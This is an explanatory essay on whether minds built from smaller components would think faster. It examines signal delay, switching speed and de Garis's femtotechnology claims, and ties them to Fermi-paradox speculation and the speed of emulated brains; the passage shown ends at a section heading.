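# Would Minds Built from Smaller Parts Think Faster? Signalling Speed, Density and the Limits of Physics

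## Size, delay and speed in a thinking machine

The speed of a thinking machine, whether a brain or a computer, depends on how quickly its parts change state and how long signals take to pass between them. Smaller parts can sit closer together, so signals travel shorter distances, which suggests that smaller machines should be faster. If every part and wire in a computer were a million times smaller, would the computer think a million times faster?

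Some writers argue that minds built from smaller parts would think faster, and they extend the argument beyond atoms to machines with parts the size of a proton, which by one estimate would outperform molecular computers by a factor of 10^24. A more cautious view holds that fast minds should be compact but will have to be built from ordinary atoms. A third view is that size is the wrong quantity to consider, because a system's energy limits how fast it can change, a result in quantum mechanics known as the Margolus-Levitin bound. Comparing these views requires a few lengths and a few distinct measures of speed.

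### From neurons to nucleons

A component here means the smallest part of a computer that stores or changes one bit. In a chip, that is a transistor, and in some future machine it might be a single molecule. The nearest equivalent in a brain is the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another.

Nerve cells are much larger than transistors. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a survey of the physics of measuring brain activity, gives densities for mouse cortex that work out to one neuron per cube 22 micrometres on a side and about one synapse per cubic micrometre. Lammers reported from the chip conference IEDM that the manufacturer TSMC had made working test circuits with 48 nanometres from one transistor to the next, and that an Intel team had made a transistor whose gate, the part that turns the current on and off, was 6 nanometres long. An atom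 is about 10^-10 metre across, so roughly 480 atoms would span TSMC's 48 nanometres. A nucleon (a proton or neutron) is about 10^-15 metre across. Engineering with parts that small, called femtotechnology, is still hypothetical.

No signal travels faster than light, so the distance a signal must cross sets a minimum delay. Sandberg (2018) notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that light travels about a foot in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond).

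| Object | Width | Time for light to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | about 0.1 m | 0.3 nanoseconds |
| One neuron's share of cortex | 22 micrometres | 70 femtoseconds |
| Transistor, with its spacing | 48 nanometres | 0.16 femtoseconds |
| Atom | 10^-10 m | 3 × 10^-19 s |
| Nucleon | 10^-15 m | 3 × 10^-24 s |

The last two rows are five powers of ten apart. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Femtotech*, an essay proposing computers made of quarks and gluons, skips "picotechnology" on the grounds that "nature provides nothing at the picometer scale". (The essay's factor of 100,000 between atom and nucleus fits a single nucleon. The heaviest nuclei are some ten times wider, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.) The million-fold shrink therefore has a problem separate from speed. A 48-nanometre transistor would end up 48 femtometres wide, a few times wider than a large nucleus and thousands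 of times smaller than any atom, and ordinary matter has no building blocks in that range.

### Steps that wait and steps that don't

Switching time is how long one component takes to change state. It is around a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) for a fast transistor and around a millisecond for a nerve cell. Crossing time is how long a signal takes to travel from one side of the machine to the other.

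"Thinking faster" is ambiguous too. It may refer to serial speed, the number of steps that depend on one another that a machine completes per second, or to throughput, the total number of operations per second across all components, dependent or not.

Adding 1,024 numbers shows the difference. A single adder must do 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 adders, the machine can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on until one total remains, which takes ten rounds. Another 512 adders would not help, because each round depends on the results of the round before. Sandberg uses a general form of this example and contrasts it with simulating three bodies moving under one another's gravity, a task that can hardly be split at all. The computer must work out where the bodies will be at one moment before it can start on the next. A million computers could simulate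 a million such trios at once, but none would finish its own calculation any sooner. Computer scientists call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and a machine cannot complete a task in fewer steps than that, however much hardware it has.

Language models run into the same limit. A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, ran the model Kimi K2.5 on two Nvidia systems. The first, using B200 chips, peaked at 4,021 tokens a second per chip across all users, while each user received about 29 tokens a second. The larger GB200 NVL72 system produced about three times as many tokens per chip, but each user still received them at a similar rate.

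### The delay ratio

Whether crossing time matters depends on how much a component could have done in the meantime. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measured this with a simple ratio:

delay ratio = length / (signal speed × time of one step)

A signal's crossing time is the machine's length divided by the signal's speed, and the ratio is the number of steps a component could take in that time. When the ratio is far below 1, the delay between parts is negligible, but when it is above 1, distant parts must wait for each other's signals.

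For a human brain, Sandberg took a length of 0.1 metre, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, which gives a ratio of 0.1 / (100 × 0.001) = 1. He put a 1999 microprocessor at between 0.001 and 0.01, and the Internet at about 3. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of step. For the Internet, with his length of 1,000 kilometres and signals near light speed, it is about 3 if a step takes one millisecond, but about 3 million if a step is a one-nanosecond processor cycle.

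The brain's figure is also uncertain. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) stimulated one spot on the brain and timed the response at others, in 74 epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the brain's surface. In adults, signals along the long fibres between distant regions travelled at about 3 to 6 metres per second, with delays of 20 to 30 milliseconds. Putting those speeds into Sandberg's formula raises the ratio to between 17 and 33. That is probably a little high, since the researchers timed the peak of each response, which includes some activity in the receiving cells. A millisecond is also a very short step for a neuron. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* takes 100 firings a second as the usual maximum, which makes the step ten milliseconds, and arrives at a range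 of 0.1 to 10. The ratio seems to be somewhere around 1, possibly well above it, so signal delay matters in a brain.

Chips have become more like the brain in this respect since 1999. *CLIP-3D* (2026), a study of how to model stacked chips, puts the time for a signal to cross 10 millimetres of an older 45-nanometre chip at under 500 picoseconds. At two billion cycles a second, one cycle lasts 500 picoseconds, so the ratio of crossing time to cycle time is just under 1. The largest AI chips are about three times that distance across, which would give a ratio of up to 3 at the same signal speed, and signals can be much slower on the thinner wires of newer chips.

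In a working chip the delays are even longer, because signals pass through more than wire. In *DGNA*, Liu, Chen and Carlson (2026) timed reads from the on-chip memory cache of Nvidia's H100. Reads took 295 cycles from the near half of the cache and 470 from the far half. The extra 175 cycles cover the round trip, including any routing circuits on the way, so they don't measure the wires alone. But a part of this chip that needs data from the other side still waits far longer than the hundredth of a step that Sandberg allowed in 1999. Links between chips add further delay. In Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says that when engineers tune AI hardware for quick responses, "the bulk of the delay is communication".

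A ratio above 1 does not stop a machine from working. Sandberg explains that people can react quickly with slow brains because local systems do most of the fast work by themselves, and slower, wider systems contribute when needed. But when a chain of steps has to cross the machine, the distance adds a delay at every crossing.

With the ratio in hand, the million-fold shrink becomes a small calculation. Let t be the switching time, take it as the time of one step, and let S be the delay ratio. A step that needs a signal from the far side takes one switching time plus one crossing time, or t(1 + S). Now make the machine k times smaller and leave the switching time and the signal speed as they were. The same step takes t(1 + S/k), so the gain in serial speed is

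(1 + S) / (1 + S/k)

However large k becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1 + S. A million-fold shrink makes a machine with a ratio of 1 at most twice as fast, and one with a ratio of 33, the top of the range for the brain, about 34 times as fast. For the machine to think a million times faster, its components would also have to switch roughly a million times faster, and moving them closer together does not speed up their switching. Most of the disagreement about very small minds is over whether some other physical effect would.

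Signal speed may also change with size. Van Blooijs and colleagues point out that in nerve fibres insulated with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to the fibre's diameter. If that held at every smaller size, a brain scaled down evenly would have shorter fibres but proportionally slower signals, so a signal would take just as long to cross it.

### A model network

Every argument here uses the same example, an imaginary machine called the model network. It has 10^15 components, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain. At human speed, each component performs one step per second on average, and the whole network takes about 0.1 seconds to react to something.

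The component count of 1.2 × 10^15 is the mouse density of one synapse per cubic micrometre multiplied by the human brain's volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres. This is likely an overestimate, since much of the brain is wiring with few synapses in it. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* cites about 10^14 spines, the small knobs that carry most excitatory synapses, for the human cortex alone. The rate of one step per second is a bit slow. A simulation study, *Effect of Ionic Diffusion on Extracellular Potentials in Neural Tissue*, treats five firings a second as typical of a cortical neuron. The two errors are in opposite directions, and neither matters much for claims that span 24 powers of ten.

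Multiplying the assumptions together gives a throughput of 10^15 steps per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reached the same number by other methods. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. The exact match is partly luck, because an arithmetic operation differs from a step at a synapse.

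The reaction time matters more for questions of speed. *Brain limits*, a page on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, starts from a person's ability to recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. At a millisecond per synapse, that allows a chain of at most 100 synapses. (The one step per second is an average over components that are idle most of the time; each step takes about a millisecond when it happens.) In one reaction, then, the model network makes about 10^14 steps, of which no more than 100 can follow one after another. Almost all its power is throughput, and its serial speed is far lower than a pocket calculator's.

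A mind that reacts slowly can be large. Sandberg says a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend 30,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in 0.1 second, before delays began to limit it. If the same mind ran a million times faster, the limit would fall to 30 metres.

### Two ways to shrink

An engineer who halves the width of every component in the model network can build either of two machines. The first has the same 10^15 components in an eighth of the volume. Signals have half as far to travel, so crossing time halves if signal speed stays the same, and serial speed may rise. The second has the original volume and eight times as many components. It has eight times as much room for memory, and eight times the throughput if the smaller components work at the old rate, but it is as wide as before, so a signal takes just as long to cross it.

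Shrinking components by a factor of a million in width could produce two very different machines. One keeps the same 10^15 components and shrinks from the width of a brain to 100 nanometres, about the space that two of TSMC's transistors take up side by side. The other stays the size of a brain and holds 10^33 components. An argument that multiplies the gain from the first machine's shorter distances by the gain from the second's extra components doesn't describe either machine.

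Chipmakers have mostly taken the second course. For decades they have used smaller transistors to fit more on each chip, and they make the chip itself as wide as they can. *Are Lovelace GPU L2 caches partitioned like the Ampere ones?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, quotes the company's technical overview of its Blackwell processor, which joins two pieces of silicon, each as large as the printing equipment can produce.

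## The case that every step down in scale makes minds faster

The Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis multiplies the gain from shorter distances by the gain from extra components. His calculation, published in H+ Magazine and reproduced in Ecstadelic's *Beyond Nanotech*, compares two blocks of the same size. One is made of nanotechnology, with parts about a nanometre (10^-9 metre) across, and the other of femtotechnology, whose parts would be a million times narrower.

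The femtotechnology block has room for a million times as many parts along each edge, so it holds a million cubed, or 10^18, times as many in total. Each part is also a million times closer to its neighbours, so a signal travelling at the speed of light reaches them a million times sooner. Multiplying 10^18 by 10^6 gives 10^24, and de Garis concludes, for what he calls an obvious reason, that femtotechnology would be a trillion trillion times more "performant" than nanotechnology.

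The calculation is appealing because it depends only on geometry and the speed of light, not on a particular computer design, and because it fits the direction technology has taken so far. De Garis (2011), in *Femtotech computing at the femtometer scale using quarks and gluons*, describes a progression from "millitech" to "microtech" to nanotech, and expects that humans or their AI successors will eventually feel confined by nanotech. (The essay first appeared on KurzweilAI, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Femtotech* is a copy of it.) He also sketches how quarks and gluons, the particles inside a nucleon, might act as logic gates, though he admits his designs work only "in principle".

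### Below the nucleus

The same reasoning applies at every scale. If parts become k times smaller, k^3 times as many fit into the same block and neighbours are k times closer, so by de Garis's method performance rises by a factor of k^4. Each thousandfold reduction in size therefore multiplies performance by 10^12. Going from nanometres to femtometres takes two such reductions, which gives the 10^24.

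De Garis also suggests a smaller "attotech", with parts 10^-18 metre across, that would use the W and Z particles, which carry the weak nuclear force. In *SETI at the Particle Level* (2014), a post on the interstellar exploration blog Centauri Dreams, Paul Gilster reports that de Garis has considered "zeptotech", a thousand times smaller again, which would use particles that may not exist. The final step would be to the Planck length, about 10^-35 metre, where current theories of space and gravity no longer work. The k^4 rule would make a Planck-scale machine 10^80 times better than a femtotechnology one, and 10^80 is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. De Garis doesn't give that figure, but it shows a weakness in his method, because the rule sets no minimum size and any limit has to come from physics that it leaves out.

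He also thinks that competition would leave all advanced minds little choice but to shrink. An "artilect" (his term for an artificial intellect) made of nanometre parts could not compete with one made of femtometre parts, so it would rebuild itself at the smaller scale. It would soon face rivals there that were smaller still.

### Goertzel, Kurzweil and Smart

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took up the idea after conversations with de Garis. His essay *There's Plenty More Room at the Bottom* (2011) takes its title from Richard Feynman's 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", which foresaw nanotechnology. Goertzel points out that Feynman's proposal once looked as far-fetched as femtotechnology does now. He is more careful than de Garis about the physics. He says nanotechnology is difficult engineering that relies on mostly known physics, but femtotechnology quickly raises questions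 that physicists can't answer, such as whether extremely dense "degenerate" matter could exist under ordinary gravity.

Goertzel suggests that AI might answer them. A machine only slightly better than people at physics might work out how to make stable structures from such matter, and computers built that way could then run a far more capable AI. He treats small parts as a means to greater intelligence, though perhaps not a necessary one, since he strongly suspects that AI could far surpass humans without them.

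The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave dates for these steps in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in a passage quoted in a review on the website Fourmilab. He supposes that nanometre-scale engineering is practical by 2032, and projects that the scale of engineering shrinks 5.6-fold each decade, or about a thousandfold in forty years. That puts picometre engineering in 2072 and femtometre engineering in about 2112.

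At Kurzweil's rate, engineers would reach the width of an atom in about 2045 and the width of a nucleon in 2112. Progress would have to continue for the 67 years in between, at scales where there is nothing in nature to build with. Kurzweil filled this gap with electrons and placed femtometre engineering inside the quark, where he thought there were "intricate mechanisms". The Fourmilab reviewer objects that physicists regarded quarks as points with no internal structure when Kurzweil wrote, and still do. The reviewer adds that Feynman argued from the well-understood behaviour of atoms, while Kurzweil extended a straight line on a graph. This criticism seems right, and it also applies to de Garis's "millitech to nanotech" progression. Each of those earlier steps used atoms, so their success is poor evidence about a step that can't use them.

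John Smart, a futurist, arrives at a similar prediction from biology. *The transcension hypothesis* (Acta Astronautica, 2012) compares civilisations to developing organisms. Much about a living thing's history is unpredictable, but some outcomes recur so reliably that identical twins turn out alike. Smart proposes that civilisations also have a developmental path. As they advance, they move into "inner space", meaning denser, smaller and more efficient arrangements of matter and energy, until they reach something like a black hole. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) summarises this idea as "our destiny is density". He thinks black holes may be ideal places to compute, to harvest energy and to merge with other civilisations that have taken the same path.

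Others have had similar ideas. In 1998, the cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by the size of the smallest things they can manipulate, whereas the older Kardashev scale ranks them by how much energy they use. The philosopher Clément Vidal compared the two scales in a table that Centauri Dreams reprints, and he too expects black holes to attract advanced civilisations.

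Smart's hypothesis doesn't depend on the factor of 10^24, or even on tiny parts, because a black hole's density comes from how much mass sits in a small region. But he has very little evidence for a claim about the destiny of every civilisation. He says that the most complex networks have always moved inward, but we know the technological history of only one species on one planet, and chipmakers' preference for smaller transistors covers only a few decades of it.

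### Minds inside particles

If minds keep shrinking as they advance, the oldest ones should be the smallest. De Garis uses this to answer the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked at Los Alamos in 1950 where all the other civilisations were. The galaxy is old enough for them to have spread across it many times over. De Garis says they are all around us, living inside elementary particles, too small for anyone to notice.

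He developed the idea in another essay for H+ Magazine, "X-Tech and the Search for Infra Particle Intelligence". In the extracts that survive in Daily Grail's *Are Super-Intelligent Aliens Hiding Within Our Atoms?*, he says he chuckled at the idea at first and took it seriously only later. He thinks beings who still send radio signals are unlikely to be the most intelligent, so he wants a search for infra-particle intelligence (SIPI) alongside the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

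It is hard to say what such a search would look for. De Garis offers one clue, that all particles of a given type are "carbon copies" of each other. But physicists can already explain this. In quantum field theory, every electron is an excitation of the same underlying field, so one electron can't differ from the next.

The sameness of particles is evidence against inhabitants. A mind that remembers or computes must be able to be in different states, so two particles with different minds inside would not be identical. Under the Pauli exclusion principle, which applies only to identical particles, no two electrons can share a state, so the electrons in an atom spread out into shells. If each electron had its own inhabitants, an atom's electrons could all crowd into the lowest shell, and chemistry would be very different. Protons and neutrons obey the same principle inside nuclei. This makes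 it very unlikely that civilisations live in the particles of ordinary matter. It doesn't rule out a specially built clump of nuclear matter elsewhere in the galaxy, but nobody has proposed a way to look for one. One reader of Centauri Dreams argued that searching for computing at this scale is not science until someone shows that it is possible.

Smart's version predicts that a civilisation's stray radio signals will reliably stop once it produces minds that are no longer biological. It also predicts that planets with signs of life will be rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy, because the oldest civilisations there would already have left. Testing the first prediction means finding a civilisation's signals and then watching them stop.

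Both men also need their explanation to apply to practically everyone, as readers of Centauri Dreams noticed at once. Even if some civilisations shrink, others should remain large enough for people to detect, and biological minds need not disappear because they have built artificial ones. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), Jason Wright and colleagues call this mistake the "monocultural fallacy", which means taking behaviour that is plausible for one culture and extending it to every culture of every species for the whole history of the galaxy. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that even a mechanism that removed 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to resolve the puzzle, since it would leave ten out of every thousand.

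De Garis would presumably answer that competition is the cause, and Smart answers that civilisations which resist are rare "developmental failures". Competition seems too weak, because it acts only between minds that meet. A civilisation light years from its nearest rival can stay large as long as no rival arrives.

A civilisation could also shrink and spread at the same time. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a rational civilisation run largely by AI would still send out some probes, to gather knowledge and to insure itself against disaster. He calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of light speed needs 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collector in space could supply in a few hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star system within about 100 light years.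 A civilisation that did all its thinking inside a speck of nuclear matter could easily spare that much energy. Ivliev concludes that old civilisations with this ability probably never arose within reach of the solar system.

Milan Ćirković's survey *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) classes Smart's idea under the "transcendence hypothesis", that civilisations turn into something nobody would recognise as a civilisation. He traces this hypothesis to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and regards it as the first solution proposed to the paradox. It remains a weak solution, but a mind could run faster at a smaller scale whether or not any alien had ever tried it.

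### What the factor of 10^24 counts

De Garis multiplies two numbers, but only the 10^6 relates to speed. The other, 10^18, is the number of extra parts, which add throughput.

Light takes 33 picoseconds to cross a cube one centimetre on each side, whatever the cube contains. Each edge holds 10^7 parts if they are a nanometre wide, and 10^13 if they are a femtometre wide. If we generously assume that each part takes one step in the time light needs to reach its neighbour, the delay ratio equals the number of parts along an edge, so it rises a million-fold. The smaller parts let neighbours exchange signals a million times sooner without reducing the wait for an answer from the far side.

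A formula like the one for a shrinking machine gives the gain for steps that cross the block. If switching becomes k times faster while the width stays the same, such a step goes from t(1 + S) to t(1/k + S), where t is the old switching time and S the old delay ratio. Serial speed rises by a factor of

(1 + S) / (1/k + S)

which never exceeds 1 + 1/S. With switches that take a picosecond, the centimetre cube starts with a ratio of 33. Making its switches a million times faster would speed up such steps by about 3 per cent.

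The table compares this block with a machine that shrinks but keeps the same number of parts, assuming that switching gets a million times faster in both and signals travel at light speed.

| | Same number of parts, smaller machine | Same size of machine, more parts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | unchanged | 10^18 times as many |
| Crossing time | a million times shorter | unchanged |
| Delay ratio | unchanged | a million times higher |
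| Serial speed, steps between neighbours | 10^6 times higher | 10^6 times higher |
| Serial speed, steps that cross the machine | 10^6 times higher | almost unchanged if the ratio was already well above 1 |
| Throughput | 10^6 times higher | 10^24 times higher |
| Throughput per unit of volume | 10^24 times higher | 10^24 times higher |

If switching keeps pace, de Garis's number is correct as a measure of total computing rate, since a given volume of femtotechnology would perform 10^24 times as many operations per second as the same volume of nanotechnology. (On the rival view that energy fixes a machine's total number of operations, dividing the same energy among more parts would add none.) But no single mind in that volume would think 10^24 times faster. The femtotech machine is best pictured as 10^18 shrunken copies of the nanotech machine, each running a million times faster than the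 original. These minds could try many ideas at once, but when one conclusion depends on another, they would be no quicker than a single copy, just as extra adders don't help once every pair of numbers has one.

The factor of a million is too high because it comes from dividing a nanometre by a femtometre, which are units of length rather than the distances between real particles. In diamond, where atoms pack unusually tightly, each atom takes up a cube about 0.18 nanometres on a side. In the middle of a large nucleus, each nucleon takes up a cube about 1.8 femtometres on a side. The ratio of these lengths is 10^5, the same as de Garis's own figure for atom and nucleus.

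That missing factor of ten enters the calculation four times, once for distance and three times for density, so the correct product is 10^5 × (10^5)^3, or 10^20. This is ten thousand times less than de Garis's figure. To get a ratio of a million, he has to compare a cube one nanometre wide, which holds about 180 carbon atoms, with a part smaller than the space one nucleon occupies. He could argue that a molecular switch needs more than one atom, but a nuclear switch might need more than one nucleon too. Counting the three quarks in each nucleon separately would only triple the density.

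An improvement of 10^20 would still be extraordinary. The model network's 10^15 components form a cube with 10^5 along each edge. If each component were one atom, spaced as in diamond, the network would be 18 micrometres wide, a little less than one neuron's share of cortex, and light would cross it in 60 femtoseconds. If each were one nucleon, the network would be about 0.18 nanometres wide, and light would cross it in 6 × 10^-19 seconds. It would then fit into the space of one carbon atom in diamond, but it would weigh about as much as a human cell.

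### What has to be true

The atom-sized network would think 100,000 times faster than the diamond-spaced one only if several other conditions held, all of which De Garis takes for granted in the calculation.

1. Switching has to speed up in step with distance. Suppose that a component takes a picosecond to switch, whether it is an atom or a nucleon. The diamond-spaced network then has a delay ratio of 0.06, so by the 1 + S rule no amount of shrinking can make it more than 6 per cent faster. Nearly all of the promised gain in serial speed therefore depends on nucleons switching faster than atoms.

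2. Machines with parts this small have to be possible. In October 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to write widely about AI risk, asked a mailing list whether there was any physical basis for believing that anyone could build mechanical structures from nucleons. Living cells prove that atoms can form complicated machinery. The Fourmilab reviewer notes that there is no comparable example for subatomic particles, even though the universe has contained a great variety of environments since the big bang. De Garis himself concedes that nobody has ever isolated a quark.

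3. Each part has to hold a bit. A component must have at least two states that last long enough to be useful, and some other part of the machine must be able to read and change them. Packing 10^15 times as many particles into a volume adds that much memory only if each nucleon can do this as well as an atom can.

4. The heat has to get out. A block of fixed size that performed 10^20 times as many operations, with the same heat from each, would have to pass 10^20 times as much heat through every square centimetre of its surface. The heat from each operation might well increase, too. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that nuclear interactions involve far more energy than the ones today's computers use, and suspected that a femtotechnology civilisation would think very fast while consuming enormous amounts of power.

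5. Faster parts have to make a faster mind. Shortening each of the 100 or so dependent steps in one of the model network's reactions would shorten the reaction. Extra components would help only if the task could be divided further, or if the added memory and parallel work let the network reach the same answer in fewer steps.

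## The case for small minds built of ordinary matter

A mind built from molecules would avoid two of the conditions that de Garis takes for granted, because living cells already use molecules as machinery and to store information. It would still have to be compact to limit signal delay, but its parts could be as large as atoms, or much larger, without slowing it much.

### An inch per step

The physicist Frank Wilczek argued for compact minds in a newspaper column, "Intelligent life elsewhere? Maybe it's hiding", which his list of *Publications in the Wall Street Journal (Wilczek's Universe)* dates to 15 February 2018. Wilczek shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for work on the strong interaction, the force that binds quarks together, so he knows de Garis's proposed building material well, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

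Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) quotes Wilczek's main passage. He imagines a computer that runs at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion steps a second. Light travels just over an inch between steps. He concludes that powerful thinkers who need to exchange up-to-date information can't be much farther apart than that. He adds that a very advanced civilisation would keep its technology small if it wanted to be "both quick-witted and coherent".

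Like de Garis and Smart, he uses this to explain why nobody has found other civilisations. Rough Type's *AI*, a post by the writer Nicholas Carr, quotes his prediction that they would "expand inward" because they would lose patience waiting for replies from far away. His explanation has the same weakness as the other two: it has to hold for practically every civilisation. But such minds would be easier to find than minds inside particles. One reader of Centauri Dreams notes that a cloud of dust-sized thinkers would still use energy, so it would be warmer than ordinary dust.

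A one-inch cube of diamond contains about 3 × 10^24 atoms, or three billion for every component in the model network. A designer who accepted Wilczek's limit could use millions of atoms for each component and still have space left over.

Sandberg turns the same idea into a general rule in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* If all parts of a spherical machine must stay in step, its radius can't exceed half the distance light travels in one step, or a quarter if a reply has to come back. A step of one nanosecond allows a radius of 15 centimetres, and a step of one femtosecond allows about 0.15 micrometres. A computer the size of the Earth could take only 25 steps a second. Sandberg's 1999 paper adds that faster machines must get smaller only until they reach the greatest density and switching speed their materials allow. After that, designers have to deal with delay in some other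 way.

### How large a fast mind can be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example is a simulation of a whole human brain on fast hardware. He writes in *Superintelligence* (2014, quoted in Milan, 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*) that at 10,000 times human speed such a mind could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

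Neither speed would require a very small machine. If one signal has to cross the machine in each reaction, a mind at human speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across, and this limit shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up. Wilczek makes the stricter assumption that every step needs fresh information from the whole machine. A reaction contains up to 100 dependent steps, so his assumption makes the limit up to 100 times smaller.

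| Speed-up over a human | Time for one reaction | Maximum width, one crossing per reaction | Maximum width, 100 crossings per reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 seconds | 30,000 km | 300 km |
| 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 3 km | 30 m |
| 1 million | 100 nanoseconds | 30 m | 30 cm |
| 1 billion | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm | 0.3 mm |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 picoseconds | 0.03 mm | 0.3 micrometres |

At these widths, signal travel alone would take up the whole reaction, so a real machine would have to be somewhat smaller. The human brain falls between the two columns, because signals between its distant regions take 20 to 30 milliseconds a trip and have time for only three to five crossings in a reaction. With five crossings, a mind running a million times faster than a person could be six metres wide, and with 100 it could still be larger than a human head.

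In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy run by "ems", his word for emulated human brains. His chapter *Scales* estimates their top speed by comparing wires with nerves. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, between a million and 300 million times faster than signals in nerve fibres. If signal delay were the only limit, an em with brain-sized hardware could run faster than a human brain by the same factor, and an em with smaller hardware could run faster still.

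But the hardware also has to compute when each simulated neuron should fire. According to Hanson's chapter, a real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in 1.5 picoseconds. If simulating one firing took 10,000 of those switching times, the em would run about a million times faster than a person. That speedup is only at the bottom of the range that signal delay would allow, so making the machine smaller would gain little unless its circuits or software also got faster.

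### The model network in a cubic millimetre

Suppose that each component of the model network is 10 nanometres wide, about a fifth of the spacing in TSMC's test circuits. A cube of 10^15 components would have 100,000 along each edge, making it one millimetre wide. Light crosses that distance in 3.3 picoseconds, which is 30 billion times shorter than the human reaction time of 0.1 seconds. If signalling delay were the only limit, the network could therefore think 30 billion times faster than a person. If each of the 100 steps in a reaction required a signal to cross the cube, it could still think 300 million times faster.

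The components would have trouble switching fast enough. A step that takes a millisecond in the brain would have to take 33 femtoseconds, about a thirtieth of the switching time of a fast transistor. Heat would be a worse problem in such a small space.

The calculation also optimistically assumes that signals move at the speed of light and that wires take up no space. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* says that wiring is likely to be significant if everything must connect to everything else. If wires filled 99.9 per cent of the volume, the network would be ten times wider, at one centimetre, and signal delay would allow a speed-up of three billion if each reaction needed one crossing.

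The arrangement of the components matters more. Chips hold most of their transistors in a thin layer, and a single layer of 10^15 components, each 10 nanometres wide, would form a square 32 centimetres across. Light takes about a nanosecond to cross the square, which reduces the possible speed-up to about 100 million. Rearranging the same components into a cube would shorten the longest signal paths by a factor of about 300.

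Light crosses the atom-sized version of the network in 60 femtoseconds, so delay would allow a speed-up of 1.7 × 10^12 with one crossing per reaction. Sandberg puts the limit for molecular computers at about 10^15 changes of state per second, because faster changes each involve more energy than the chemical bonds can withstand, and the machine starts to break up. At that limit, the brain's one-millisecond step would take one femtosecond, a speed-up of 10^12. In ordinary matter, then, delay and switching both limit the speed-up to roughly a trillion times human speed.

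Even then, distance hardly matters for neighbouring parts. In his 2018 paper, Sandberg calculates that atoms in diamond could exchange signals at light speed in 1.2 × 10^-18 seconds, about a thousandth of the shortest molecular switching time. By the 1 + S rule, bringing neighbours closer could speed up their exchanges by only about 0.1 per cent.

Tasks in which every step has to cross the whole network are the exception. With femtosecond switching and a 60-femtosecond crossing, the delay ratio is 60, so a network made of smaller parts could run such a task up to 61 times faster, a gain De Garis could fairly claim. But the atomic network would complete 100 of these steps in 6.1 picoseconds, about 16 billion times faster than a person completes one reaction. Signalling is therefore no strong reason to build with anything smaller than atoms until a mind already thinks at more than ten billion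 times human speed.

### Fast minds and small bodies

Apart from signalling speed, a fast mind might want to be small because everything around it would seem to move very slowly. Bostrom imagines a person thinking at 10,000 times normal speed who watches a friend's dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for hours. A fall of one metre would seem to last about an hour and a quarter. Moving a human-sized arm would be just as tedious. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, says such a mind might cope by being tiny or by living in a virtual world.

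Hanson thinks the size of body that an em could naturally control shrinks in proportion to its speed, so an em running 1,000 times faster than a person would suit a body about a millimetre tall. Gravity would seem weaker to it, and winds stronger. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he explains that movable body parts have natural periods of vibration, and that controlling them well requires reaction times about as short as the shortest of those periods. Human limbs have periods of a fraction of a second, similar to human reaction times. Smaller limbs have shorter periods, so they suit faster brains. Sandberg supports this relation, noting that many physical systems have response times proportional to their length.

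A commenter on Overcoming Bias complained that predictions about tiny ems rested on too many assumptions. Hanson replied that the link between speed and body size is linear and comes from "very basic physics", but that it holds only if the em wants natural control of a body. Another comment suggested that a fast em might have no body and just send emails, and a reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a compact brain could have a large body. Both objections seem right, and Hanson's condition already allows for them.

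His relation therefore implies that a small body makes a fast mind more useful, but it gives little support to the idea that small parts make a mind faster. An em at 1,000 times human speed could run on hardware up to 30 kilometres wide while controlling a body one millimetre tall, as long as the part of the hardware that moved the body was close to it.

A fast mind would also see less. Sandberg explains that a sensor that takes readings more often collects less light in each one. An eye that took a million times as many pictures each second would have a millionth of the light for each, and in dim surroundings the image would be lost in random noise. Very fast minds would therefore do better in bright places, or if they spent most of their time thinking about things they already knew.

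### Large minds in layers

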